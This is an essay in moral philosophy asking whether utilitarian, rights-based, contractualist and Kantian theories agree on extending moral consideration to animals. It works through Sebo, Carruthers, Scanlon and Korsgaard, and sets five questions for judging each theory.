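# Do Rival Ethical Theories Agree on Extending Moral Consideration to Animals and Other Non-Humans?

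## The claim being tested and the terms it needs

Moral philosophers disagree about which beings count morally in their own right. Some include only humans, or only beings who can reason. Others include every animal that can feel pain, and some include plants, ecosystems or possible artificial minds. Since the 1970s a growing number of philosophers have defended wider moral consideration, which means extending moral consideration beyond humans, above all to animals that can feel. Ruiz (2026), in *Beyond the Expanding Circle*, calls moral inclusion the dominant view of moral progress. The best-known defenders of wider moral consideration argued from an ethical theory they took to be correct. A newer argument holds that because nobody can be sure which ethical theory is true, including more beings is the safer choice.

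Jacy Reese Anthis and Eze Paez (2021), in *Moral circle expansion*, argue that humanity should ideally extend moral concern to all sentient beings, meaning those capable of good and bad experiences. They call the ethical case for this "fairly robust" and rest it on the claims that all sentient beings matter at least to some extent and that humans currently consider the interests of only some of them. They support the first claim with an argument from the philosopher Oscar Horta. Part of deciding what to do is finding the reasons for and against each option. An option's good or bad effects on anyone it might touch supply such reasons, and an option can benefit or harm any sentient being. So a person who leaves a sentient animal out of the decision has left out a reason. Anthis and Paez add that the argument needs no further assumption about ethics. They think it is compatible with consequentialism,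 which judges acts by their results, with deontology, which judges them by duties and rights, and even with the view that all sentient beings matter but some matter more.

They then ask what follows if this account of who matters is mistaken. Suppose a community gives its limited resources only to individuals with some property P. It comes to believe that P is unnecessary and shares the resources among a much larger group, so those with P get far less. If the old belief was right, the community has seriously wronged them. Anthis and Paez reply that a community should expand its concern only when the correct rule for choosing under moral uncertainty recommends it. For theories that put numbers on how desirable an option is, and whose numbers can be placed on a common scale, they take the rule to be maximising expected choiceworthiness. An option's expected choiceworthiness is the average of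 how strongly each theory supports it, weighted by one's credence (the probability one gives) in each theory. They hold that this rule recommends including all sentient beings. They also appeal to history, in which communities have far more often excluded a group that mattered than included one that did not.

This reasoning depends on the premise that sentient beings matter for their own sake. Some contractualists and Kantians deny that premise, so the compatibility Anthis and Paez describe holds only among theories that already accept it. The appeal to expected choiceworthiness is supposed to persuade doubters too, but Anthis and Paez give no credences and no figures for the stakes, and their conclusion again begins from "the plausible assumption that sentient beings matter". The historical record is weaker support than it seems, because its clearest errors concern humans, such as the victims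 of slavery. A philosopher who thinks that only rational agents matter can condemn all of those errors without conceding anything about hens. Anthis and Paez are mainly concerned with the long-term future. They worry that a society with too narrow a circle of concern might one day mistreat artificial minds on an enormous scale, and they suggest that concern for farmed animals now may make concern for such minds more likely later.

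Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, goes further in *Moral Circle Explosion*. He concludes that, all else being equal, people should give at least some consideration to every being that might matter, on any theory that might be correct. In his example, someone is 90% confident in a theory on which a certain killing is permissible and 10% confident in one on which it is wrong. It seems a mistake for that person to go ahead as if the 10% were zero. Sebo reasons about plants in the same way. He thinks that only sentient beings matter and that plants are not sentient, but he gives plants a little weight because he could be wrong on either point. When insects, other invertebrates and some future AI systems are included, quintillions of beings have a claim to some consideration.

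Sebo admits that inclusion is risky because people may put objects ahead of subjects, but he judges the opposite mistake to be worse. He proposes considering every being with a non-negligible chance of mattering, while giving priority to those more likely to matter. Sebo (2024), in *The Edge of the Moral Circle*, summarises the longer version of the argument in his book *The Moral Circle*, where he sets the threshold at a one in a thousand chance. In the book, he starts from premises that he says are widely accepted, such as that people should reduce and repair the harms they cause, and he aims for arguments that most or all reasonable views can accept. The essay also contrasts his approach with that of Jonathan Birch, whose book *The Edge of Sentience* is also precautionary. Birch relies on uncertainty about which beings are sentient and avoids arguing from uncertainty about ethics itself.

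That difference matters because the tools people use for risk may not carry over to moral doubt. Sebo addresses this objection in *Jeff Sebo* (2025), an Examining Ethics podcast interview. Being unsure about ethics looks much like being unsure how bad a pandemic will be if ethics describes objective truths, but the likeness is harder to see if ethics only expresses a person's deepest values. Sebo answers that people can be unsure even about their own values, and that acting under moral doubt is then a bet on what they would value with more information and fewer contradictions. He would replace the question "do they matter?" with "might they matter?"

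### Standing, status and duties

A being has moral standing if it counts morally in its own right, so that others can wrong it. Sebo explains the idea by comparing a person with a painting. People may have a duty not to destroy either one, but they owe that duty to the person in the first case and to the painting's admirers in the second.

Moral status concerns how much, or in what way, a being with moral standing counts, though usage varies. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, Jaworska and Tannenbaum use "moral status" both for whether a being counts at all and for how much it counts, and note that others call the same thing "moral standing". *Moral Status* (2022) links these two senses to the philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster's distinction between moral considerability and moral significance.

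Two beings can have the same moral status even when one has more at stake. Suppose a rescuer can save either an elephant or a mouse, and the elephant would suffer more. The rescuer can choose the elephant for that reason alone and still hold that a given amount of suffering counts the same in both animals. This is unitarianism, the view that there is one moral status, so equal interests count equally whoever has them. On a hierarchical view, some beings with moral standing count for less than others even when their interests are alike. The rescuer may then have a second reason to choose the elephant, because its suffering matters more than the same amount of suffering in the mouse.

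People owe a direct duty to the being their action affects. An indirect duty concerns that being, but people owe it to someone else, such as themselves or other people. Tom Regan (1985), in *The Case for Animal Rights*, illustrates the difference with a neighbour who kicks someone's dog. On an indirect-duty view, the neighbour has wronged the owner, by upsetting them and damaging their property, but has not wronged the dog. In the same way, someone who smashes a car's windscreen wrongs the car's owner and not the car.

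Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. It requires less than rational agency, which is the capacity to choose ends and act for reasons one can assess. A newborn baby is sentient long before it is a rational agent, which is one reason much of the debate about animals also concerns infants.

### Singer and Regan

Two theories usually support the case for inclusion. In *All Animals Are Equal*, Peter Singer (1986) argues for equal consideration of interests, which means giving the same weight to like interests, whoever has them. This does not require equal treatment. A pig cannot vote, so it is pointless to discuss its right to vote. A stone has no interests because nothing done to it can make it suffer, whereas a mouse has an interest in not being tormented. Singer therefore treats sentience as the only defensible boundary of concern, and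 he regards intelligence as no better a place to draw the line than skin colour. He calls it speciesism to favour the lesser interests of one's own species over the greater interests of another, and he considers this a prejudice with the same structure as racism. He asks researchers who experiment on animals whether they would perform the same experiment on an orphaned human baby if many people would otherwise die and no other subject were available. If they would refuse, he argues, their readiness to use an ape or a cat is simple discrimination, since adult mammals are at least as aware of what is happening to them as an infant is.

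Regan rejects this kind of theory because it places value in experiences rather than in the individuals who have them. He argues that utilitarians treat a person or an animal like a cup whose contents, sweet or bitter, have value while the cup itself has none. In one of his examples, a man kills his rich and disagreeable aunt and gives a large part of her money to a children's hospital. This produces more happiness than misery, which appears to make the killing right on a utilitarian view. Regan concludes that individuals have inherent value, that all who have it have it equally, and that each therefore has a right never to be treated as a mere resource. In his preface to a later edition of *The Case for Animal Rights*, the book that shares the essay's title, Regan (2004) gives this value to every "subject-of-a-life", a being with perceptions, desires, memories and a welfare that matters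 to it. He draws a deliberately cautious line at mentally normal mammals of a year or more, but argues that birds very probably qualify and that fish may. He holds that no total of benefits to others can justify intentionally harming such a being. He therefore wants to abolish commercial animal farming and the use of animals in science, where others would reform them.

### Five questions for every theory

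"Some moral consideration" is a very broad phrase. Someone who would only stop boys from tormenting a cat can accept it, and so can someone who would close every farm. Asking five questions about each theory makes the phrase more definite.

1. *Is cruelty without serious purpose wrong?* The typical case is someone who hurts an animal for fun or out of indifference.
2. *Is the wrong done to the animal itself?* Someone can condemn the cruelty and still think that its only victims are the animal's owner, other people or the cruel person's own character.
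3. *Are killing and use limited even when painless?* Here the case is a farmer who gives a pig a good life and then kills it without pain or fear.
4. *Do equal interests count equally across species?* If a dog and a human would feel the same pain to the same degree, the question is whether the dog's pain gives an equally strong reason to prevent it.
5. *Must large resources go to non-humans?* A theory may forbid harming animals and yet require very little spending on them.

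Answering "yes" to one question does not settle the next. Singer and Regan both condemn cruelty and think animals count in their own right, but they disagree about whether a farmer may raise and kill a pig for food. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals*, Gruen and Monsó explain that on a utilitarian view like Singer's, painlessly killing an animal that has lived happily can be right if people would otherwise go hungry. Regan objects to the practice itself, however kind the farmer is, because it treats the pig as a resource.

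The theories also differ over resources. Literary Hub's *Will Humanity Ever Fully Include the Nonhuman World in Its Moral Circle* describes a rescue team that can treat either ten elephants or ten million ants. Even if one elephant has far more to lose than one ant, a theory that adds up interests may favour the ants, provided that ants have interests at all. If there are enough small animals in the world, such a theory could require spending a large share of any budget on them. Regan refuses to justify harm to one individual by adding up benefits to others. The three goals he lists in his essay are ending animal experiments, animal agriculture, and commercial and sport hunting and trapping. These goals mostly require people to stop doing something, and they leave open how much people must spend.

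### Three meanings of "robust"

Calling the case for inclusion robust could mean that every ethical theory worth taking seriously supports it, that most theories do, or that the theories a person finds most credible do. It could also mean that inclusion has the highest expected choiceworthiness, however many theories support or oppose it. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. Anthis and Paez stress how many views their argument fits, but they also invoke the rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness.

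An invented example shows how much they can differ. A charity can fund a clinic for people or move a large number of hens out of cages. Its director has 60% credence in a theory on which animals have no moral standing, 25% in a hierarchical theory that steeply discounts the hens' suffering, and 15% in a utilitarian theory that gives comparable suffering equal weight. Suppose that all three theories can use the same units. The clinic is better by 10 units on the theory without animal standing and by 4 on the hierarchical theory. On the utilitarian theory, moving the hens is better by 100 units because there are so many of them.

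Weighted by credence, the case for the clinic comes to 6 + 1 = 7 units and the case for the hens to 15. The hens win on expected choiceworthiness, although two of the three theories, holding 85% of the director's credence, favour the clinic. The result also depends on how far ahead the utilitarian theory puts the hens. If the margin were 40 units instead of 100, the case for the hens would come to 6 and the clinic would win, even though each theory's recommendation and the director's credence in it would be the same.

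The same director may not need arithmetic to decide whether burning a hen for amusement is permissible. The utilitarian and hierarchical theories both forbid it, and so does the remaining theory if, like Kant's, it condemns cruelty to animals because cruelty hardens people towards one another.

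## Contractualism and beings who cannot make agreements

The charity director choosing between a clinic and hens gave most credence to a theory on which animals have no moral standing. Some of the most developed theories of that kind come from contractualists, who hold that moral rules are the rules people would agree on under suitable conditions. Animals cannot agree to anything, but some contractualists think the theory can still give them moral standing. In *Much Ado About Nothing?*, an article on the political philosopher Brian Barry, Garner (2012) explains that advocates for animals already have utilitarian and rights-based arguments, and that adding a contractual argument for giving animals considerable moral status would have the effect of "covering all the bases".

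### Three kinds of agreement

David Gauthier treats the agreement as a bargain for mutual advantage. As Moore explains in *Gauthier's Contractarian Morality*, Gauthier aims in *Morals by Agreement* to derive moral rules from the choices of rational people who pursue their own interests and are indifferent to anyone else's. Such people accept limits on how they treat others because the others accept the same limits in return, and everyone ends up better off. Animals are probably excluded because they have no restraint to offer. A farmer who stops killing hens gives up the meat and gets no promise from the hens. Being unable to sign a contract would not by itself exclude animals, since Gauthier's agreement is purely hypothetical, as Eggers points out in *Applied Ethics: A Challenge to Contractarianism*.

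John Rawls replaces the bargain with a choice made in ignorance. Behind his "veil of ignorance", the contractors know general facts about psychology and economics, but not their own talents, tastes, plans or place in society. Any of them might turn out to be poor, so they all have a selfish reason to protect the poor. They have no such reason to protect pigs, because none of them expects to turn out to be one. But Boonin-Vail (1994), in *Contractarianism Gone Wild*, quotes Rawls as saying that the contract seems to cover only relations between persons, and that he does not claim it can settle how people should treat animals.

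T. M. Scanlon's contractualism has no veil of ignorance. His contractors know who they are, and they look for principles that nobody could reasonably reject if everyone wanted to reach agreement. To wrong someone is to treat them in a way one could not justify to them. Elmore (2021) explains in *A Critique of Scanlon on the Scope of Morality* that Scanlon therefore thinks people can wrong only beings with "judgment-sensitive attitudes", which are attitudes, such as beliefs and intentions, for which it makes sense to ask for reasons. A pig may have reasons for what it does, but it cannot assess them, and nobody can justify its slaughter to it. Scanlon also thinks that what people owe to each other is only one part of morality, and that pain is bad whoever feels it, so torturing a cat is seriously wrong even though it does not wrong the cat.

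Philosophers often call Gauthier's kind of theory contractarianism and Scanlon's contractualism, but some, including Boonin-Vail, use the two words interchangeably.

### Carruthers's argument

Peter Carruthers argues that animals have no moral standing under any version of contractualism. He made this argument in his book *The Animals Issue* (1992) and revised it in a later essay with the same title. His argument has four premises.

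1. Moral rules are the rules that rational agents would agree on to govern their dealings with one another.
2. In reaching agreement, these agents may not rely on moral beliefs they already hold, because moral truths are the product of the agreement.
3. Without such beliefs, they have no good reason to reject rules that leave animals unprotected.
4. No animal is a rational agent.

Carruthers concludes that animals have no moral standing. He assumes that most animals, perhaps even bees and jumping spiders, have beliefs and desires, and that most can suffer, so new evidence of animal sentience would not change his conclusion. In his view, animals lack standing because they cannot govern themselves by universal rules such as "don't tell lies" or consider what would happen if most of a community adopted a rule. He admits that this is slightly more controversial for chimpanzees and gorillas. If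 some species did have these abilities, its members would get full standing, and so would rational Martians or, by the same reasoning, an artificial agent that had them.

The third premise looks doubtful, because many people care deeply about animals and might refuse any rule that ignored them. In *Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of the 1992 book, Carruthers replies that other people care just as deeply about dress, sexual conduct and the worship of their god. If strong feeling were enough to veto a rule, someone would veto every rule and no agreement would be possible. In the later essay he adds that some people would veto a rule giving animals standing because of the burdens it would place on them. That addition fits badly with his earlier reply, since nearly every rule burdens somebody. But he doesn't need it, because a rule that leaves animals out stands as long as nobody can reasonably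 reject it.

Animal Ethics, an advocacy group, questions the inference that moral rules protect only those who make them. Legislators, for example, pass laws that protect children. Carruthers would answer that self-interested contractors need a reason to extend protection, and his second premise rules out the obvious one, that animals deserve it. Contractualists disagree about that premise. Carruthers acknowledges in a footnote that some versions of the theory let the contractors bring moral values with them, and that the consequences for animals are then much harder to work out. He excludes such values because he wants a complete moral theory that posits nothing a scientist would have to reject. A contractualist with more modest aims can accept the contract but reject his argument about animals.

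### Why cruelty is still wrong

Carruthers thinks it would count seriously against contractualism if the theory did not imply that it is wrong for teenagers to soak a cat in kerosene and set it alight. Property rights cannot fully explain the wrong, because they protect a cat from everyone except its owner. A duty to respect the feelings of animal lovers is a somewhat better explanation, much as the owner of a beautiful old building may have a duty to the public not to deface it. But that duty does not cover cruelty that nobody can see. Carruthers imagines Astrid, an astronaut who has left the solar system for good and cannot contact anyone. Out of boredom, she ties her cat to the wall and uses it as a dartboard. Carruthers thinks this is plainly wrong, although no animal lover will ever find out. If she threw darts at the *Mona Lisa* instead, and owned it, he would regret her philistinism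 but not accuse her of doing wrong.

Carruthers argues that cruelty to a cat is wrong because it shows the person to be cruel. People often judge acts this way. Suppose a doctor in a hotel bar full of other doctors sees a man collapse and calmly goes on drinking. The others rush to help, so her inaction harms nobody, and the man had no special claim on her. Her inaction still shows that she is callous. Contractors would care about character because people act largely from habit and feeling, and because everyone will need help at some point. They would agree on a duty to develop sympathy for one another, and cruelty to a cat shows a lack of it. Kant explained the wrongness of cruelty in a similar way. A kind person still helps the cat for the cat's sake, but Carruthers holds that such kindness counts as a virtue because of what it does for humans.

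Astrid will never meet another human, so her cruelty cannot lead her to mistreat one. In *Contractualism and Character*, another chapter of the 1992 book, Carruthers answers that contractors consider a trait's effects only when deciding which traits to require. Once they have decided, Astrid is at fault for not having become the kind of person everyone had reason to want, whether or not her failure has any further effects.

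Carruthers's account protects animals very little. He criticises people who hunt for sport, and a driver who leaves an injured dog howling by the road to avoid missing a hair appointment. He does not criticise farmhands whose work makes animals suffer, or technicians who test detergents on them, because he thinks earning a living is a serious motive and people can harden themselves to animals without hardening themselves to humans. He also argues that painless killing shows no cruelty, because sympathy for someone's death is sympathy for the plans it cuts short, and animals have no long-term plans.

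For Carruthers, even the rule against cruelty to animals depends on a society's customs. In Western societies people keep pets and teach children kindness by telling them not to hurt the cat, so attitudes to animals and to humans become linked. Where people do neither, Carruthers says, someone who slowly strangles a dog to improve the taste of the meat may not be displaying cruelty. Most people who condemn cruelty would find this hard to accept, because they think the dog's pain makes the act wrong wherever it happens.

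### Infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities

Infants and people with the most severe cognitive disabilities or advanced dementia cannot make agreements. The "argument from marginal cases" uses this fact to object to excluding animals for lacking rational agency. Either these humans have no moral standing, or something other than rational agency is enough for standing, and some animals probably have that too. Carruthers regards this as a graver threat to contractualism than the case of Astrid's cat, because nobody would accept a theory that permitted Astrid to use her senile grandfather as a dartboard.

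Carruthers rejects some ways of answering it. Rawls lets the contractors choose on behalf of their descendants, which would bring in every human child. Carruthers thinks this fails in Scanlon's version of contractualism, where some people know that they will never have children. He relies instead on two arguments about what would happen if the rules left some humans out.

One argument for giving rights to all humans but not to animals is a slippery slope argument. No sharp line separates a baby from an adult, or mild dementia from severe. If only rational agents had rights, unscrupulous people could keep moving the line until it excluded people who plainly are rational agents but whom others consider deviant or unintelligent. The line between humans and other animals is much easier to see, so drawing it there doesn't create this danger.

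The other argument concerns social stability. People love their children and ageing parents as much as they love anything. If the law treated an infant as a kind of property, the state could use it in a painful experiment and pay the parents compensation, and parents would resist with violence. Contractors want rules that people can bring themselves to live by, so they would give every human full standing. Carruthers argues that pets do not gain standing this way because attachment to them is rarely so deep and may not be a universal part of human nature. Some societies have practised infanticide without collapsing, but he replies that they justified it by religious tradition and were often close to starvation.

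Both arguments make an infant's standing depend on the psychology of adults. The case for including infants would weaken if parents cared less, or if officials could reliably enforce a line between humans who can make agreements and those who cannot. Carruthers denies that this makes infants second-class, since they end up with the same standing as everyone else. But many people believe that torturing a baby would wrong it even in a stable society where no one loved it. His arguments also allow contractors to grant standing to beings who cannot contract when this serves those who can, which raises the question of why animals could not gain standing in the same way.

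### Boonin-Vail and Robinson

Boonin-Vail grants Carruthers's arguments for the sake of discussion and tries to show that they have much broader implications than Carruthers wants. In *Commentary*, Robinson (1994) raised objections on Carruthers's behalf, which Boonin-Vail reports and answers in *Reply*.

Carruthers and Boonin-Vail first disagree about the feelings of animal lovers. Carruthers says that anyone upset by suffering on factory farms can avoid thinking about it, just as prudish people can avoid thinking about other people's sex lives. Boonin-Vail replies that a contractor behind the veil of ignorance does not know whether they will be someone who slightly prefers meat sauce to tomato sauce or someone deeply distressed by how the meat is produced. The distress would be worse than giving up meat sauce, so the contractor would condemn factory farming. The contractor would not accept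 a ban on gay sex, because it would harm gay people far more than it would spare those who disapprove.

Robinson objects that contractors have no moral beliefs and so cannot find farming morally repugnant, while ordinary squeamishness fades when the suffering is out of sight. Boonin-Vail answers that contractors can foresee having moral beliefs once the veil of ignorance lifts. Foreseen disapproval is a fragile basis for protecting animals, since enough of it could also justify condemning harmless private conduct. Boonin-Vail accepts that it might, and says this would be a reason to doubt the theory.

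Boonin-Vail's argument from character is stronger. Farmhands may have a serious motive, but the people who buy the meat usually do not. Someone who chooses meat lasagne over vegetable lasagne gains a little pleasure or convenience, and paying someone else to cause the suffering does not make the buyer less indifferent to it. Robinson replied that contractors have less to fear from indifferent people than from brutal ones. Boonin-Vail agrees, but says that contractors would still rather not depend on indifferent people when they need help, and he reminds Carruthers of the driver on the way to the hairdresser.

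Carruthers could say that shoppers keep their attitudes to animals and humans separate, but drivers might do so too. To condemn the driver and excuse the shopper, he needs evidence that indifference to animals is linked to indifference to people in drivers but not in shoppers. His evidence is a remark from an officer of the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals that people who are cruel to animals are also likely to be cruel to humans, but this does not distinguish the driver from the shopper.

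Boonin-Vail also argues that either infants and animals both have moral standing or neither does. Contractors want people to care about infants and animals for their own sake, because in each case this benefits rational agents. Carruthers concludes from this that infants have standing, but he calls the belief that animals have it an illusion. Robinson answered that contractors would accept more restrictions on the treatment of these humans than on the treatment of animals. Boonin-Vail accepts this but says that having fewer rights is different from having none.

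Carruthers can still reply that contractors can require people to be kind to an animal without giving it any claim against them. Contractors have a special reason to give infants such a claim, because parents would never accept a rule that protected their children only as property. So Boonin-Vail's objection about shoppers is stronger than his objection about standing.

### Ways of bringing animals in

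Scanlon describes one way contractualism could include animals. Trustees could reject principles on animals' behalf, and people would then owe duties to the animals themselves. As Elmore reports, Scanlon considers this consistent with his theory and sees its appeal, since someone who torments an animal may feel guilty towards the animal. He hesitates for two reasons. Trustees would object only to causing pain, which he thinks morality in a broader sense already condemns, so they would make little practical difference. He also thinks humans, including infants and people with severe disabilities, have a different moral status from animals. He accepts trustees for those two groups because they are born to humans and belong to a kind that normally develops the relevant capacities.

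The philosopher Matthew Talbert, whom Elmore follows here, finds this arbitrary. Scanlon asks which principles people could reasonably reject if they thought carefully enough, rather than which they actually reject, so in effect every adult already has an idealised trustee. Talbert also argues that if being born human is enough, whatever the individual's capacities, Scanlon is still open to the charge of speciesism. Elmore adds that if an owner kicks a dog, the dog's trustee could object to the betrayal of its trust as well as to the pain. But he then argues that the relationship, and the dog's capacity to form one, explain the duty without the trustee. His case for animals therefore rests mostly on a different theory.

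Carruthers thinks nobody would appoint trustees for animals unless they already believed that animals deserved protection. In his lecture notes, *Contractualism on animals (1)*, he adds that trees have a good of their own and could have trustees too. Humphreys suggests a reply based on Goodpaster's distinction between counting at all and counting for much, so that trees could have standing without this placing absurd demands on anyone. That reply weakens the objection about trees, but it does not explain why contractors would appoint trustees. Trustees for animals are consistent with Scanlon's theory but are an addition to it.

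Another proposal is to let the veil hide each contractor's species. Regan suggested this, and Mark Rowlands, who devotes a chapter of *Animal Rights* to contractarianism, has developed the idea furthest. He argues that people do not earn their species or their ability to reason, any more than they earn their sex or the class they are born into. Since Rawls uses the veil to stop unearned advantages from shaping the rules, Rowlands concludes that it should hide species and the ability to reason too. Contractors would then reject battery cages, because they might turn out to be hens.

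Carruthers objects that the veil is meant to exclude factors widely agreed to be morally irrelevant, and that most people do not think species is one of them. He also thinks that hiding species behind the veil would separate morality from its purpose, which is to let rational agents live together. But his first objection rests on an admission that whoever designs the veil relies on prior moral beliefs about what is relevant. Rowlands can reply that he relies on such beliefs too, but applies them more consistently. His proposal follows from Rawls's theory if the veil exists to cancel every unearned advantage, but changes the theory if the veil exists to secure fair terms among people who cooperate. It cannot work in Scanlon's version of contractualism, because the contractors know who they are.

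In *Contractualism and the Moral Status of Animals*, Swanson (2011) defends a looser definition of a contracting agent, based on three characteristics that animals have. This also changes the theory, since Carruthers's contractors must be able to think about rules.

Andrew I. Cohen starts from contractarianism, the version that seems least promising for animals. In *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism* (2016), he argues that contractarians can give many animals enough standing to require "decent treatment", and that Gauthier sometimes made the theory sound less inclusive than it is. In *Contractarianism and Interspecies Welfare Conflicts* (2008), he argues that contractors can agree to norms that recognise the standing of some animals, and that these norms might then limit how people compare human and animal welfare. Cohen allows that some beings may have more standing than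 others. Standing still comes from agreement in his proposal, but the contractors need some reason to want such norms. Contractors who care about animals have a reason, but Gauthier's bargainers care only about their own interests, so they would need a further assumption to reach the same result.

### Answers to the five questions

| Version | Is cruelty wrong? | Does it wrong the animal? | Are painless killing and use limited? | Do equal interests count equally? | Must large resources go to animals? |
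|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier's bargain | Only if it affects people | No | No | No | No |
| Carruthers | Yes, where it shows bad character | No | Hardly at all | No | No |
| Scanlon without trustees | Yes | No | Mainly where they cause pain | No | No |
| Scanlon with trustees for animals | Yes | Yes | Depends on what trustees may object to | Left open | Left open |
| A veil that hides species | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
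| Cohen | Yes, for many animals | Yes, for many animals | Depends on the norms | Not necessarily | Left open |

Rawls has no row of his own because he declined to apply the contract to animals.

The theories differ on resources more than the table shows. Carruthers opposes devoting more moral effort to animals while millions of people go hungry, and he hopes to "roll back the tide" of public concern for animal welfare. Under Scanlon's theory, people who want to help animals can reasonably reject a principle that would force them to ignore animal suffering, but they cannot reject one merely because it allows others to ignore it. Most animals are wild, so contractors who did not know their species and gave weight to the odds would want a large share of the budget to go to wild animals, provided there was some way to help them.

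## Kantian ethics and whether animals are ends in themselves

Carruthers's explanation of why cruelty is wrong resembles the one Immanuel Kant gave in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). Kant held that people owe nothing to animals themselves, and critics have often treated this as a reason to reject his ethics. Some of his modern followers think he drew the wrong conclusion from his own principles. The Harvard philosopher Christine Korsgaard makes the most detailed case for this in *Fellow Creatures* (2018), where she argues that people should not eat animals or experiment on them.

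### What Kant meant by "humanity"

Kant's formula of humanity requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in everyone else, as an end and never merely as a means. As Birch (2020) explains in *The place of animals in Kantian ethics*, Kant used "humanity" almost as a technical term for rational agency. Any rational being would have humanity in this sense, whatever its species. Kant's ethics centres on humans only because he took them to be the one rational species on Earth.

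The formula alone is compatible with duties to other beings, but Kant rules them out with a claim about what it is to have a duty to someone. According to *Korsgaard's Duties towards Animals* (Müller 2022), Kant thought that when one person has a duty to another, the second person's will constrains the first. Both share in making the moral law and recognise its authority, so each can hold the other to it. A dog cannot hold anyone to the moral law, so Kant concluded that nobody has duties to dogs.

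Kant did think people have duties concerning dogs. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he argues that cruelty to animals dulls a person's feeling for the animals' suffering, and so weakens a disposition that helps people treat one another well. People owe it to themselves to cultivate such dispositions, so someone who tortures a dog violates a duty to themselves. *Korsgaard on animals and ethics* quotes a passage in which Kant discusses a man who shoots his dog because it is too old to work. Kant says the man violates no duty to the dog, which "cannot judge", but damages the kindness he ought to show other people.

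On the basis of these duties, Kant condemned hunting for sport and ingratitude towards working animals, and he wanted people to kill animals painlessly whenever possible. He denied that the duty to cultivate sympathy requires vegetarianism, but Müller cites two later Kantians, Dan Egonsson and Lara Denis, who think it does. A strict follower of Kant therefore need not accept all his practical advice.

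### Moral spillover

Robert Nozick objected to this kind of view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If cruelty to animals is wrong only because it leads to cruelty to people, then someone who keeps a clear line between the two seems to do nothing wrong. Birch replies on Kant's behalf that the duty does not depend on whether cruelty to people actually follows. A person who tortures animals but remains gentle with people has still failed in a duty to themselves to cultivate their capacity for empathy.

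This answers Nozick, but the duty still depends on psychology. Some people may be unable to develop empathy. Cruelty can't damage a capacity they lack, so it appears that they could torture a dog without violating any duty. Carruthers could condemn Astrid because his contractors choose which traits to require of everyone. Kant's duty concerns what cruelty does to the person who commits it, so the exception is harder for him to avoid. Birch calls the view "abominable" for this reason, and most people would agree that a dog's protection shouldn't depend on its torturer's personality.

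Müller raises two further problems. First, people feel sympathy for animals they encounter, so a duty to cultivate sympathy may do little for animals they harm without seeing, such as the hens that laid their eggs. Second, the duty is weak. It exists to help people fulfil their duties to one another, so it would make no sense to let it override those duties. Müller compares doing so to refusing to let a person in need use a piece of land because its beauty is good for the owner's character.

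Korsgaard argues that the indirect view is incoherent. If animals resemble people closely enough for someone to be cruel to them, she says, then whatever makes cruelty to people wrong should also make cruelty to animals wrong. Kant could reply that the resemblance affects human feelings without giving the animal any moral claim, but this reply is unattractive. Birch suggests that Kant might recommend a kind of imitation love for animals, which has the warmth of love but not the belief that they matter for their own sake.

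### Korsgaard's argument

Korsgaard had long defended the formula of humanity by asking what people must assume about themselves when they act for reasons. Kahn illustrates her reasoning in *Korsgaard's Expanded Regress Argument* (2023) with a piece of chocolate. Someone who decides to eat it takes eating it to be good. Chocolate is not good in all circumstances, so something must make it good in this case. Wanting it is not enough, because a person with gout may want red meat that will make them ill. The chocolate may add to their happiness, but Korsgaard, following Kant, holds that happiness is good only if the person deserves it. She thinks this search for conditions ends at the person's own power of rational choice, which they must treat as unconditionally good. They cannot consistently value that power in themselves and ignore it in others, so they must value every rational agent.

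This argument does not cover hens, because hens do not make rational choices. In *Fellow Creatures*, Korsgaard argues that if choosing an end is what makes it good, then no option is better than any other until the person has chosen. Yet someone who is hungry already sees food as good while deciding whether to eat. Korsgaard's own example is someone deciding whether to grow vegetables. That person has not chosen yet, so they cannot value the garden out of respect for their own choice. They value it because it would be good for them.

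Birch reconstructs the argument in four premises, which he marks with asterisks to distinguish them from the premises of her earlier argument.

- Premise 1*: Nobody can rationally decide to pursue an end without seeing it as good before they decide.
- Premise 2*: To see it as good at that stage, they must take themselves, as sentient beings, to be beings whose natural inclinations it is good to satisfy.
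- Premise 3*: Any being whose natural inclinations it is good to satisfy has fundamental value.
- Premise 4*: Nobody can claim fundamental value as a sentient being without granting it to other sentient beings.

It follows that anyone who decides to pursue an end must regard all sentient beings as having fundamental value. Korsgaard's new argument differs from her old one in its first two premises. She earlier thought people had to see themselves as rational agents who give value to ends by choosing them, and she now adds that they must also see themselves as creatures whose hunger and tiredness make food and sleep worth having. Both arguments move from oneself to others in the same way.

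Korsgaard uses "animal" to mean what Birch calls a "sentient being". Bernstein notes in *Fellow Creatures*, a review of her book, that plants or machines would also count if they turned out to be sentient.

Korsgaard still has to answer Kant's claim that duties require a shared moral law. *Précis of fellow creatures*, her summary for a 2022 symposium on the book, does so by separating an active and a passive sense of being an end in oneself. Rational agents are ends in the active sense because they can make laws for themselves and others through their choices. A being is an end in the passive sense if its good is worth pursuing for its own sake, and this includes every sentient animal. McLear (2020), in another review titled *Fellow Creatures*, explains that Korsgaard compares animals to Kant's "passive citizens", such as women, children and servants, whom the law protected although they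 could not vote. The comparison shows that a law can protect beings who had no part in making it, but not that lawmakers must extend that protection, so Korsgaard still needs the four premises.

### Can we value ourselves as animals, or must we?

Birch doubts premise 1*. He thinks he could regard eating a cake as bad and eat it anyway without being any less rational. His main objection is to premise 2*. People can value themselves as sentient beings, and many do, but Korsgaard needs to show that they must do so to act rationally at all. To show this, she needs at least one end that everyone has to regard as good even though it does nothing for them as rational agents.

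Korsgaard's examples are food, sex, comfort, and freedom from pain and fear. Birch imagines an orthodox Kantian who deals with them separately. Rational agents have to value food as a condition of their own agency, because they cannot go on reasoning if they starve. They can value comfort and freedom from pain and fear for the same reason. Reproduction might also count, at a stretch, because it keeps a community of rational beings going. Sex for enjoyment does not support anyone's reason, so it looks like the example Korsgaard needs. But rational agents do not have to regard it as good, since Kant himself did not and could still act for reasons.

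Birch's treatment of pain is less convincing than his treatment of food. A mild toothache on a free afternoon hardly interferes with anyone's reasoning, but almost everyone would think it worth relieving. An orthodox Kantian can reply that someone who saw no good in relieving it would be strange but not irrational.

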